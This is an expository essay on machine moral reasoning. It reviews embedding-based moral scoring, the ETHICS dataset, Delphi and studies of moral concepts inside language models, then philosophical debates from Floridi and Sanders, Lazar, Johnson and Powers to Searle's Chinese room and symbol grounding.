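A second line of research looked for moral associations directly in text, without an agent. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that software trained on ordinary text picks up human stereotypes, such as the idea that women are less suited to prestigious professions. Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reasoned that if text carries prejudices, it should also carry more acceptable attitudes, such as disapproval of murder. In 2019 they introduced a system for detecting these attitudes, and *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) describes an extended version.

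The system relies on a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, in this case 512 of them. Training gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar the sentences are. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. To score an action, the researchers put it into a question and compare the question with two opposite answers:

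bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

The score is positive if the question is closer to "Yes, you should" than to "No, you should not", and negative if it is closer to the second.

Here is an example with made-up numbers and two dimensions instead of 512. Let "Yes, you should" be (0.8, 0.6), "No, you should not" be (1, 0), and "Should I kill time?" be (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The question's similarity to "yes" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and its similarity to "no" is 0.6, so its bias is 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36. If "Should I kill people?" is (0.96, 0.28), its similarity is 0.936 to "yes" and 0.96 to "no", so its bias is −0.024. The real system repeats this for ten forms of question, including "Is it okay to ...?" and "Is it good behavior to ...?", and averages the results.

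The scores were small but often sensible. "Kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047, although the verb is the same. "Greet my friend" scored highest among the actions with added context, at 0.036. But "torture prisoners" scored slightly above zero, and "eat animal products" scored −0.061, lower than "kill people". "Be vegetarian" was negative as well. Schramowski and colleagues also found that they could raise a harmful action's score by adding pleasant adjectives. "Harm people" scored −0.058 and "harm good people" −0.035. When the victims were "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny", the score for harming them became positive, at 0.019. The system was evidently adding up the pleasantness of the words, whereas a person would think the victims' good qualities made the harm worse, if they made any difference.

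The same researchers retrained the encoder on different collections of text to see whether its scores would follow the source. Some did, such as the score for "go to church", which ranked 11th among the tested actions after training on religious books and national constitutions and 94th after training on news from 1987. Other results are hard to take as a record of anyone's values. After training on the religious and constitutional texts, "kill people" ranked 67th, above "be moral" at 121st. The system also scores actions that never occur in its training text, so a change in a score need not reflect what the writers thought about the action.

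Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, got better results by replacing the original encoder with one based on BERT, a language model from Google. They compared the scores for simple verbs with a separate measure of how closely each verb is associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also found a way to score phrases without using the answers. They took a set of verbs that ranged from clearly good to clearly bad, encoded them as questions, and used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the direction along which the encodings differed most. They called this the moral direction, and scored each new phrase by how far along that direction it lay. If the direction in the made-up example were (−0.8, 0.6), "Should I kill time?" would score 0 and "Should I kill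 people?" would score −0.6.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, asked people for their moral judgements, which neither of the earlier correlations involved. They put the same yes-or-no moral questions to 29 students and 234 online participants, and BERT's scores correlated with the two groups' answers at 0.78 and 0.79. Squaring these figures shows that the scores account for a little over 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Some of the results appear below, on a scale where −1 means everyone answered no and 1 means everyone answered yes. The researchers scaled BERT's scores so that "killing people" gets −1.

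| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Nobody had trained BERT to make moral judgements, so these correlations support the idea that ordinary text carries moral information. However, the result depended on the researchers' choice of verbs. When they picked verbs at random, the main direction in the encodings correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Moral approval is therefore one pattern among many in BERT, and finding it requires knowing roughly what it looks like. The researchers also wrote that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and that nobody should use them for advice.

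### The ETHICS dataset

Scoring short phrases such as "helping a thief" is much simpler than judging a situation. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, a larger and more varied test made up of written scenarios in five parts. Three parts correspond to theories of ethics. Utilitarianism judges actions by the well-being they produce, deontology by duties and rules, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The other two parts cover justice and commonsense moral judgement, which belongs to no particular theory. Hendrycks and colleagues described the dataset as a test of basic knowledge of ethics.

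Many of the commonsense scenarios come in pairs that differ by a few words. In one pair, the narrator shoots a gun at either a paper target or a person 100 feet away. In another, the narrator hides either as part of a game of hide and seek or because a partner is angry about the narrator's cheating. Such pairs are harder to solve by reacting to single alarming words, since both versions may contain the word "gun". Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction, without training on the dataset, to choose the morally better scenario in each of 966 such pairs. It was right for 84.16 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

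The parts named after theories test less than their names suggest, as *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples with the same five categories, shows fairly clearly. Its utilitarian part tests whether a model can judge people's well-being. A utilitarian needs that ability, but also has to add up well-being across everyone affected and accept the result even when it is unwelcome. *JETHICS* also excludes examples on which people's evaluations were split, which is sensible for a test that needs an answer key but removes most of the cases that require reasoning.

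### How Jiang and colleagues built Delphi

Delphi was a much larger attempt to teach a machine people's moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues described it in a 2021 paper and more fully in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They taught Delphi from examples rather than principles, partly because rules can conflict and partly because learning from many people's judgements reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. They admitted that some of that influence remains, since someone still has to choose the data.

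Jiang and colleagues built their model, Delphi, from T5-11B, a pretrained Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They started with a version called UNICORN, which had been trained further on common-sense questions. Moral judgement often requires common sense. For example, to see that nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, one has to know that the child could get a shock. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements.

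The Norm Bank combines about 1.7 million moral judgements from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which covers everyday situations; 144,000 from Moral Stories, based on short narratives in which a character acts well or badly; 28,000 from Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive remarks about social groups; and 21,000 from the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. Not all of these are separate human verdicts, because software produced some by rewriting others. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to learn to reject. The people who gave the original verdicts were mostly educated, white Americans doing paid online work.

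Delphi takes a short description, question or statement and returns a classification and a brief phrase, such as "it is rude" or "no, women can", without further explanation.

### What Delphi got right

Delphi's 92.8 per cent agreement with people comes from 1,000 held-out examples. Three online workers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority view counted. This is a somewhat easier test than matching the answer of a person who has not seen Delphi's, since a question may have more than one plausible answer.

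Delphi scored 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, which is at most about 1,700 judgements, and 93.2 per cent after training on all of them. The first score is more informative than the second, because a system that knew nothing about theft, illness or funerals could hardly have learned to judge so many situations from 1,700 short examples. Most of what Delphi needed must already have been in UNICORN, and much of that came from T5's pretraining on ordinary text.

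The results for general language models also suggest that machines can learn moral judgement from text. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent when given only the question, but 82.8 per cent when the prompt included up to thirty example judgements. That is too few to teach morality, so the examples probably showed GPT-3 what sort of answer the researchers wanted, and it could then use what it had already learned. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples, so some of Delphi's 13-point lead over it may come from familiarity with the task rather than better moral judgement.

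Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple actions, to test whether Delphi's verdicts would change. In their best-known series, Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meat ball rude. It also handled idioms: it gave a favourable verdict on "hitting the hay" and an unfavourable one on "hitting the roof".

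Across the 259 situations, Delphi was 16.1 per cent more accurate than GPT-3. Whenever an added detail made people's judgement more or less favourable, Delphi's moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change. Training on actions with added details helped with this. A version trained on both simple actions ("speaking") and composed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") scored 89.7 per cent, while a version trained on seven times as many examples, all of them simple, scored 87.1 per cent.

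These results best support the argument from prediction. Adding pleasant words tended to raise the Moral Choice Machine's scores, but Delphi still classed killing a bear to please a child as wrong, even though "please" is a pleasant word. Delphi's training also helped it with other tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 100 examples for each task in the ETHICS dataset, most of which was new to it, and its accuracy was between 2.5 and 100.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of T5 and UNICORN.

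### What Delphi got wrong

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever Delphi's answer disagreed with a statement, which happened for 1.3 per cent of them. The error rate was highest, at about 6 per cent, for groups defined by wealth and class, such as poor and homeless people, and was zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

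When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", errors fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore have been accurate descriptions of how the world treats poor people, since "have the right" can describe a legal situation or make a moral claim. Text contains both kinds of statement, and a system that learns from it has to work out which one a question is about. This ambiguity does not explain the remaining errors, which concerned homeless people and North Koreans, among others.

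Delphi's accuracy on customs outside the United States was uneven. It correctly classed a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. A critic could describe Delphi's output as the averaged opinion of one group of Americans, and Jiang and colleagues largely accept that description.

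Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. It had trouble with queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which pair a terrible act with a respectable purpose. Jiang and colleagues responded by building a hybrid system that breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on several rewordings of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten rules such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. An optimisation program then looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, giving extra weight to those on the whole description. The system's answer is the majority verdict in that set. For "mass genocide for greater good", the program weighs the negative verdicts on killing against Delphi's approval of achieving a greater good, and the final answer is negative.

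The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, a modest gain for the added complexity, and 2 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. Its developers can also trace how it reached an answer, which they cannot do with Delphi. The gain on difficult queries suggests that learning from verdicts had left Delphi without a reliable way to compare a large harm with a small benefit, even though it could recognise each separately.

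### Moral distinctions in general models

Jiang and colleagues concluded that general models' training does not enable them to fully predict human moral judgements, and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The newest general model in their comparison was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the general models of 2026. It is uncertain whether a specialised classifier would still predict these judgements better. But there is now less reason to build one, because there is direct evidence that general models acquire moral distinctions in pretraining, before anyone teaches them which answers to give.

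Yu and colleagues looked for such distinctions inside fourteen models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which had only been pretrained, and the other seven were the same models after further training. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they collected about 200 short scenarios and recorded each model's internal activity as it read them. They then subtracted the average activity for other scenarios from the average for these, which gave a direction associated with that concern. The method resembles the search for BERT's moral direction, but it looks for five directions instead of one.

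The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern, and checked whether posts about care, for example, lay further along the care direction than other posts did. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five concerns tended to lie further along the matching direction, though often only slightly. In the weakest cases, a random post about a concern scored higher than a random post not about it a little over 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers also used whichever layer of each network separated the posts best, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Further training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, with no consistent pattern across developers. In Qwen2.5-7B it weakened all five.

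The directions also affected what the models said. When Yu and colleagues increased a model's activity along one of them, its answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns shifted roughly in proportion. This happened for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, so the rest of the network responds to these patterns.

The study is good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network to distinguish kinds of moral concern. This ability is narrower than moral judgement. A person can recognise that an argument is about loyalty without knowing whether loyalty should take priority, and a direction that separates posts about loyalty from other posts does not determine that either.

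### From verdicts to reasons

Delphi's results show that a system trained on text and a fairly small number of labelled examples can predict people's moral verdicts on ordinary cases where they mostly agree. It often does so for combinations of circumstances that were not in its training data, so it can do more than repeat stored opinions. The results are weaker evidence that such a system can learn moral reasoning.

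But at least two explanations fit Delphi's answers about the bear. Delphi may have learned that saving a child's life can justify killing an animal and that amusing a child cannot. Or it may have learned that the words "to save" excuse most things and "to please" very little, in which case it would usually be right for a poor reason. The trouble with genocide and job creation suggests that the second explanation is at least sometimes correct. To test which explanation is right, one would need cases where only the phrase or only the moral consideration is present, such as killing a bear to save a child's drawing, or killing one for sport without knowing that it was about to attack a child. The 92.8 per cent is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because the phrase and the consideration occur together in most everyday descriptions.

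Delphi cannot explain its verdicts, because its training rewarded labels and short phrases and never required it to weigh considerations. A current language model can readily explain why a child's life matters more than a bear's, but it may have learned to predict the explanation separately from the verdict.

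## The view that responding well to moral reasons is enough

For a functionalist, a language model that explains its verdict well is reasoning only if the considerations in the explanation helped produce the verdict. Functionalists define a mental state by its role: what usually causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Believing that it is raining, for example, is roughly being in a state that the sight of wet pavements tends to produce and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. This definition does not require neurons, so a machine could in principle have the belief.

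On this view, a system reasons morally if it recognises the considerations that matter, weighs them sensibly and can be moved by them. In the case of the dreadful novel, some state inside the adviser has to register that the friend is about to give up his income. That state has to count against praising the book, more so if he has no savings, but give way to weightier considerations, such as a sign that he is in no condition to hear bad news today. If a machine's internal states work this way, the machine is weighing reasons, whether it learned about jobs and friendship from experience or from reading.

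Responding well to moral reasons is a stricter requirement than giving the right answers. Ned Block's imaginary creature, which looks up every reply in a vast table, would fail it, because each reply is stored separately and no state of the creature stands for the friend's income across all the questions where it matters. The view is also narrower than functionalism about the whole mind. A person could accept a functionalist account of reasoning but reject one of pain, because pain seems to involve more than its causes and effects, and it is less obvious that weighing one consideration against another does.

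### Mind-less morality

Some philosophers have required much less of a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They called this "mind-less morality".

Their argument depends on the "level of abstraction", their term for the set of features an observer chooses to look at. They think the question of whether something is an agent can't be answered until someone specifies the level. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings can act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (experience can change the rules by which it changes state).

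They illustrate this with MENACE, a device that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After each game, the operator removes the beads MENACE played if it lost, doubles them if it drew and quadruples them if it won, so good moves become more likely. Someone who watches a single game sees MENACE interact and choose, but cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament also sees it improve, and at that level it is an agent. A third observer, who can also see into the boxes, finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at this level MENACE is no longer adaptable.

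Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both respond to the patients' condition, make their own decisions and revise their procedures based on past results. H kills a patient and W cures one. One of the two is human and the other is a machine, but an observer at this level of description cannot tell which is which, so anyone who counts one as a moral agent should count both.

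They do not conclude that people should blame machines. They distinguish being accountable for an action, which means being its source, from being responsible for it, which means deserving praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a survivor is a source of good, even though it is playing a game. When a machine is a source of evil, the appropriate response is to repair, isolate or delete it.

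To an ordinary user, a language model plausibly meets all three criteria. It replies to messages, can continue a long task unprompted, and changes its approach when corrected. But an engineer who can see the model's fixed parameters and all the text it has received would find it no more adaptable than the beads. More seriously, none of the criteria concerns reasons. A learning thermostat in a hospital would qualify if its settings affected the patients, even if it tracked only temperatures and complaints. The argument gives a good reason to count machines among the sources of good and evil, but it leaves open whether any of them reasons morally.

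### Functional morality

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described a stage between simple tools and full moral agents. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach places every technology on two scales, autonomy (what it has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what information it can use in deciding). A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace.

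Machines with little autonomy and little ethical sensitivity have only operational morality, because their designers have foreseen the situations they will meet and chosen the responses in advance. Wallach wrote in Philosophy Now that once designers can no longer predict what a system will do with new inputs, it needs functional morality, meaning it must process moral considerations itself when it selects an action. This middle stage covers a wide range of systems. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and very little ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may be ethically sensitive but have little autonomy. A language model that only gives advice is similar to the medical program, and it gains autonomy when its user lets it send emails and spend money.

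Wallach and Allen argued on practical grounds that, in designing moral machines, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter". This differs from functionalism, which also concerns internal processes, because a machine could match a person's behaviour through an entirely different process. But engineers have a practical reason to care about the process too, since nobody can test a machine in every situation it will face. A machine that has behaved well for morally irrelevant reasons is likely to go wrong when those reasons and the morally relevant ones favour different actions.

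### Lazar's account of normative competence

The philosopher Seth Lazar has developed a version of this view for current language models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and treats moral competence as its most important part. He divides it into analytical competence, which is knowing which actions the reasons support, and practical competence, which is being disposed to take those actions. Either can exist without the other. For example, a person with good instincts who cannot explain them has only practical competence.

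Lazar asks whether a model's answer is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, because he does not expect every case to have a single correct verdict. By this standard, he judges current systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Until about mid-2022, he thought the idea of a machine with any normative competence was fanciful and regarded most technical work in machine ethics as a waste of time.

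Part of his evidence is informal. He invites readers to give a capable model a personal dilemma or a public policy question, and expects that its answer will nearly always be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. He also points out that models decide, for millions of users, which requests to help with and which to decline. The rest comes from experiments. His research group generated more than 4,000 short cases, kept 1,000 and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat, and asked again. The two lists largely matched, except that the distractions badly confused a very small model. In another experiment, which he ran with Menghang Zhu, models did as well as philosophers at writing the criteria for marking a moral analysis.

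The comparison with the median person is most convincing for written analysis of written cases. Even there, the distraction experiment compared each model's list with its own earlier list, so it is more direct evidence that models are consistent than that they are right. Lazar also acknowledges that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. A guest who would write a poor essay on tact may still notice that a joke has upset someone across the table, and these experiments do not test that ability. Lazar's group has begun testing models on first-person video but has no human results for comparison.

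Lazar also distinguishes reasoning well about one case from making consistent judgements across many, and he finds models weaker at the second. To test this, his group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven rungs, which are versions of a statement in which some good feature steadily increases. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The models put the rungs in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had each model choose between each rung and an unrelated statement, twenty times per rung, and repeated this for thirty such statements. A coherent model should choose the ladder's statement more often as it improves, so choosing it 8 times out of 20 on the third rung but only 5 on the fourth would break the pattern. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, and a model with only pretraining scored 10 per cent. With twenty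 choices per rung, chance could produce small reversals, but the gap between ranking the rungs correctly and choosing consistently is still notable.

Coherence matters to the functionalist because, as Lazar observes, current models can easily justify any side of a question. If a model's judgements fit together, its stated reasons are more likely to be the ones that produce them. Lazar thinks the evidence supports analytical competence in single cases. He suspects that nothing fundamental prevents models from acquiring the rest of moral competence, but he calls his group's focus on the analytical half a bet that might prove wrong, noting that people who want to behave better do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do it.

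Whether analytical competence is enough for moral reasoning depends on where moral reasoning ends. If it ends in a judgement, a machine needs only analytical competence, and someone who knowingly does wrong may still have reasoned well. Aristotle held that practical reasoning ends in action. On his view, a system that analysed every case perfectly but did not act on its conclusions would not have finished reasoning.

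### Learning morality without rules

Lazar thinks that nobody could write down rules for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, because the situations they might face multiply too quickly as their abilities grow. Philosophers had made a similar claim about people long before. John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that, however carefully someone writes a code of what virtue requires, applying it mechanically will in some cases strike that same person as wrong. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of a position called moral particularism, explained this by arguing that how a fact counts depends on the other facts. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if the lender stole the book from a library.

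People still acquire moral knowledge, and if they cannot get it from a complete set of rules, they presumably get much of it from cases. In the 1990s Paul Churchland argued that a child's brain builds up prototypes of things like cruelty and fairness from examples, much as it learns to recognise faces, and that people can put only a fraction of what they learn into words. Artificial neural networks also learn this way. So although top-down machine ethics failed because nobody can write morality down, this would not be an obstacle to a language model, which may be the right kind of learner.

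Marcello Guarini tried this on a small scale in 2006. He trained simple networks to classify brief descriptions of killing and letting die as morally acceptable or unacceptable, and found that they could handle some new cases without using any explicit principle. He was less optimistic about reclassification, in which people notice that they have judged two similar cases differently and change their minds about one. He thought that moral principles best explained how people do that. A language model can state principles and apply them to its own earlier answers, so it may not share this limitation. Stenseke's *How to build nice robots* has since proposed a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics, the tradition to which McDowell's paper belongs.

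The argument needs only a modest form of particularism, on which moral knowledge depends too much on context to fit into principles of a usable length. The strong form causes trouble for it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that if right actions had no pattern in common, nobody could learn from a limited number of examples to recognise new ones. A trained network is also a kind of code, a long list of numbers with instructions for combining them. If a network judged every case well, morality would have been codified, though in a form no one could read.

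A more serious weakness is that children do not learn only from examples. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry, may get hit, and then has to answer an adult who asks how he would like it. Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel, who observed American preschools in the 1970s, found that both children and adults reacted when a child hurt someone or took something. When a child broke a school convention, the reaction came from adults. Protests from victims may therefore help teach children that hurting people is different from breaking a convention.

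In pretraining, a language model is trained on many descriptions of such protests, but none of them respond to anything the model did. Reinforcement learning is closer to a child's experience, but the correction usually comes from a rater rather than someone the answer affected. When users do object, most models adjust for the rest of the conversation, but the objection has no lasting effect on their parameters.

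Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, bases an objection to machine moral reasoning on the claim that morality resists codification. If no rule determines how to extend moral examples to new cases, people do it partly by relying on a shared way of life, which makes some similarities between cases obvious and others irrelevant. A machine without that background might extend the same examples differently.

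The functionalist can reply that how someone learned to reason is not part of the reasoning. A hermit who learned about betrayal only from novels might still weigh it correctly. I see no flaw in this as a point about definitions, but a shared upbringing is also evidence of how someone reasons.

When a neighbour gives a good reason for keeping a promise, other people can assume she will apply it to new cases roughly as they would, because she learned what promises are in much the same way. Researchers can't assume this about a machine that learned very differently, so they have to test how it applies the reason to new cases.

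### Johnson's objection that machines carry their makers' intentions

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, objects to the functionalist view. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argues that a computer is an artefact that makes sense only as part of a system that includes the people who design and use it. She therefore rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from those people when judging whether the machine is a moral agent.

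Johnson starts from a traditional account of action with five conditions. An agent must have internal mental states, including an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, the internal states must cause it, it must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers can meet the last four conditions. They fail the first, she argues, because they have no mental states and, even if they did, would lack intentions that arise from freedom. Two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman they think is about to do something terrible, yet only one of them shoots her, because he freely formed an intention to do so.

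Johnson thinks computers do have another kind of intentionality, because their designers set them up to respond to inputs in certain ways. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldier who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She thinks the same is true of a program that spreads a worm across the internet and learns better ways of breaking into computers as it goes. Its designer may no longer know how it works, but "it learns as it was programmed to learn", and it acts only together with its designer and user.

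Thomas Powers, who had earlier written with Johnson about the intentions built into artefacts, came to disagree. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) accepts that artefacts carry their makers' intentions but argues that some computers could also have intentional states of their own. He imagines a computer that kills a man named Jones. If it did so because it represented where Jones was standing and that Jones was to be killed, those states would explain the killing as a person's reasons would. They would not explain it if the computer killed Jones only because an electrical surge had flipped some switches. Powers argues that the machine need not be conscious for its states to explain what it does, and he points out that nobody can find a person's reasons by inspecting neurons either.

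Powers's reply shows that having a maker does not by itself prevent a machine from having reasons. A daughter whose parents deliberately taught her to be honest can still be honest for reasons of her own. The reply is less successful as a positive argument. Powers asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, and can think of none, but there might be no such evidence for a thermostat either. The functionalist needs evidence that the computer's states respond to moral considerations in the right way.

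Johnson's conclusion is also stronger than her argument supports. She writes that we have no way of knowing whether the unpredictability of computers is like human freedom, and then concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. If we cannot know, we should suspend judgement. Her description of learning programs also fits language models poorly. Developers chose the training method and many of the later examples, but most of what a model has learned about promises and cruelty came from writers who had no intentions about the model. Johnson could answer that developers who release a system they do not fully understand are responsible for the risk they take.

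That is a good answer about responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's worry that as people lose direct control over complex machines, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what the machines do. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that designers keep a strong moral responsibility even for a learning machine that meets all of Floridi and Sanders' conditions for moral agency. On this view, calling a machine a moral agent doesn't let its makers shift the blame to it. A developer could then be fully responsible for a model's bad advice, whether or not the model had reasoned its way to it.

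## The objection that text-trained machines do not understand moral words

A critic could deny that a model had judged anything, even if researchers showed that its advice about the dreadful novel depended on the friend's income, savings and state of mind, as a functionalist requires. The critic's reason would be that the model has no idea what "income", "friend" or "lie" means. The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's broader aim is to refute functionalism.

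### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program would answer no, although that detail isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle called their view strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which uses programs as tools for studying minds.

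Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like squiggles. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and the rules a program. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

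1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs it.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument does not depend on the particular language or program, so Searle concluded that no program is sufficient by itself for understanding anything. He wrote that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that there are rules for combining them but they are not about anything. He still thought machines could think, because he considered people to be thinking machines, and he held that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

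We can make a moral version of the Chinese room by changing only the story. A man passes in a note in Chinese, asking whether he may leave his dog chained up without water while he goes away for a hot weekend. Searle matches the shapes and hands back characters that mean "that would be cruel". If the note adds that a neighbour will bring water, the rules lead him to a milder reply. Searle may love dogs, but he feels no concern for this one because he doesn't know the note is about a dog.

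This room is more of a problem for functionalists than a machine that plays a recording is, because the room's answer depends on the water. In that sense, the room gives the right output because of a morally relevant consideration. But the water affects the answer only through the shape of some characters, and nobody in the room treats the dog's thirst as a reason for anything. If Searle is right, and moral competence is defined by what a machine's outputs depend on, a machine could be morally competent without reasoning about cruelty at all.

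### Three replies to Searle

Supporters of the systems reply say that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of characters, and that this system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and characters and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders suggest that his head would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

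This exchange is unresolved. Searle argues that the system cannot understand Chinese because it is part of him and he does not understand Chinese. But a part can have a feature that the whole lacks, as a person's heart is a pump though the person is not. Searle also assumes that the Chinese subsystem knows only about shapes, which is the point in dispute. But he is right that good answers and a program do not by themselves prove that the subsystem understands.

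The scale of a language model is another reason for caution about the Chinese room argument, because our intuitions about a man with a rule book may be a poor guide to such a large process. A typical model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Someone who did one per second without stopping would need about 4,400 years to produce a token, and nearly 18,000 years to produce "that would be cruel" if each word is one token.

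In the robot reply, the computer is put inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that some of the characters he receives could come from the camera, and some of those he hands back could move the arms, without his knowing it, and he would still only be matching shapes. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that thinking is only manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal relations to the outside world.

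That is a real concession, but a program with the right causal relations might still understand. In his answer, Searle assumes that those relations would help only if the man in the room knew about them. Many philosophers now believe that what a word refers to can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know, and if they are right, the man's ignorance proves less than Searle thought.

According to the other-minds reply, people judge whether others understand Chinese by how they behave, so they should judge computers the same way. This resembles Turing's "polite convention". Searle replied that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. The distinction is sound, but his answer works only if the Chinese room thought experiment has already shown that the right program and behaviour can exist without understanding.

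Searle accepted that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, until one learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Someone who finds his Chinese room argument unconvincing has no reason to stop attributing a mind to the robot after learning this.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning in themselves, and not just for the people who read them. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. An English dictionary might define "cruel" as "willing to cause suffering", "suffering" as "pain" and "pain" as "suffering". A reader who knew none of these words could keep looking them up without ever learning what cruelty is.

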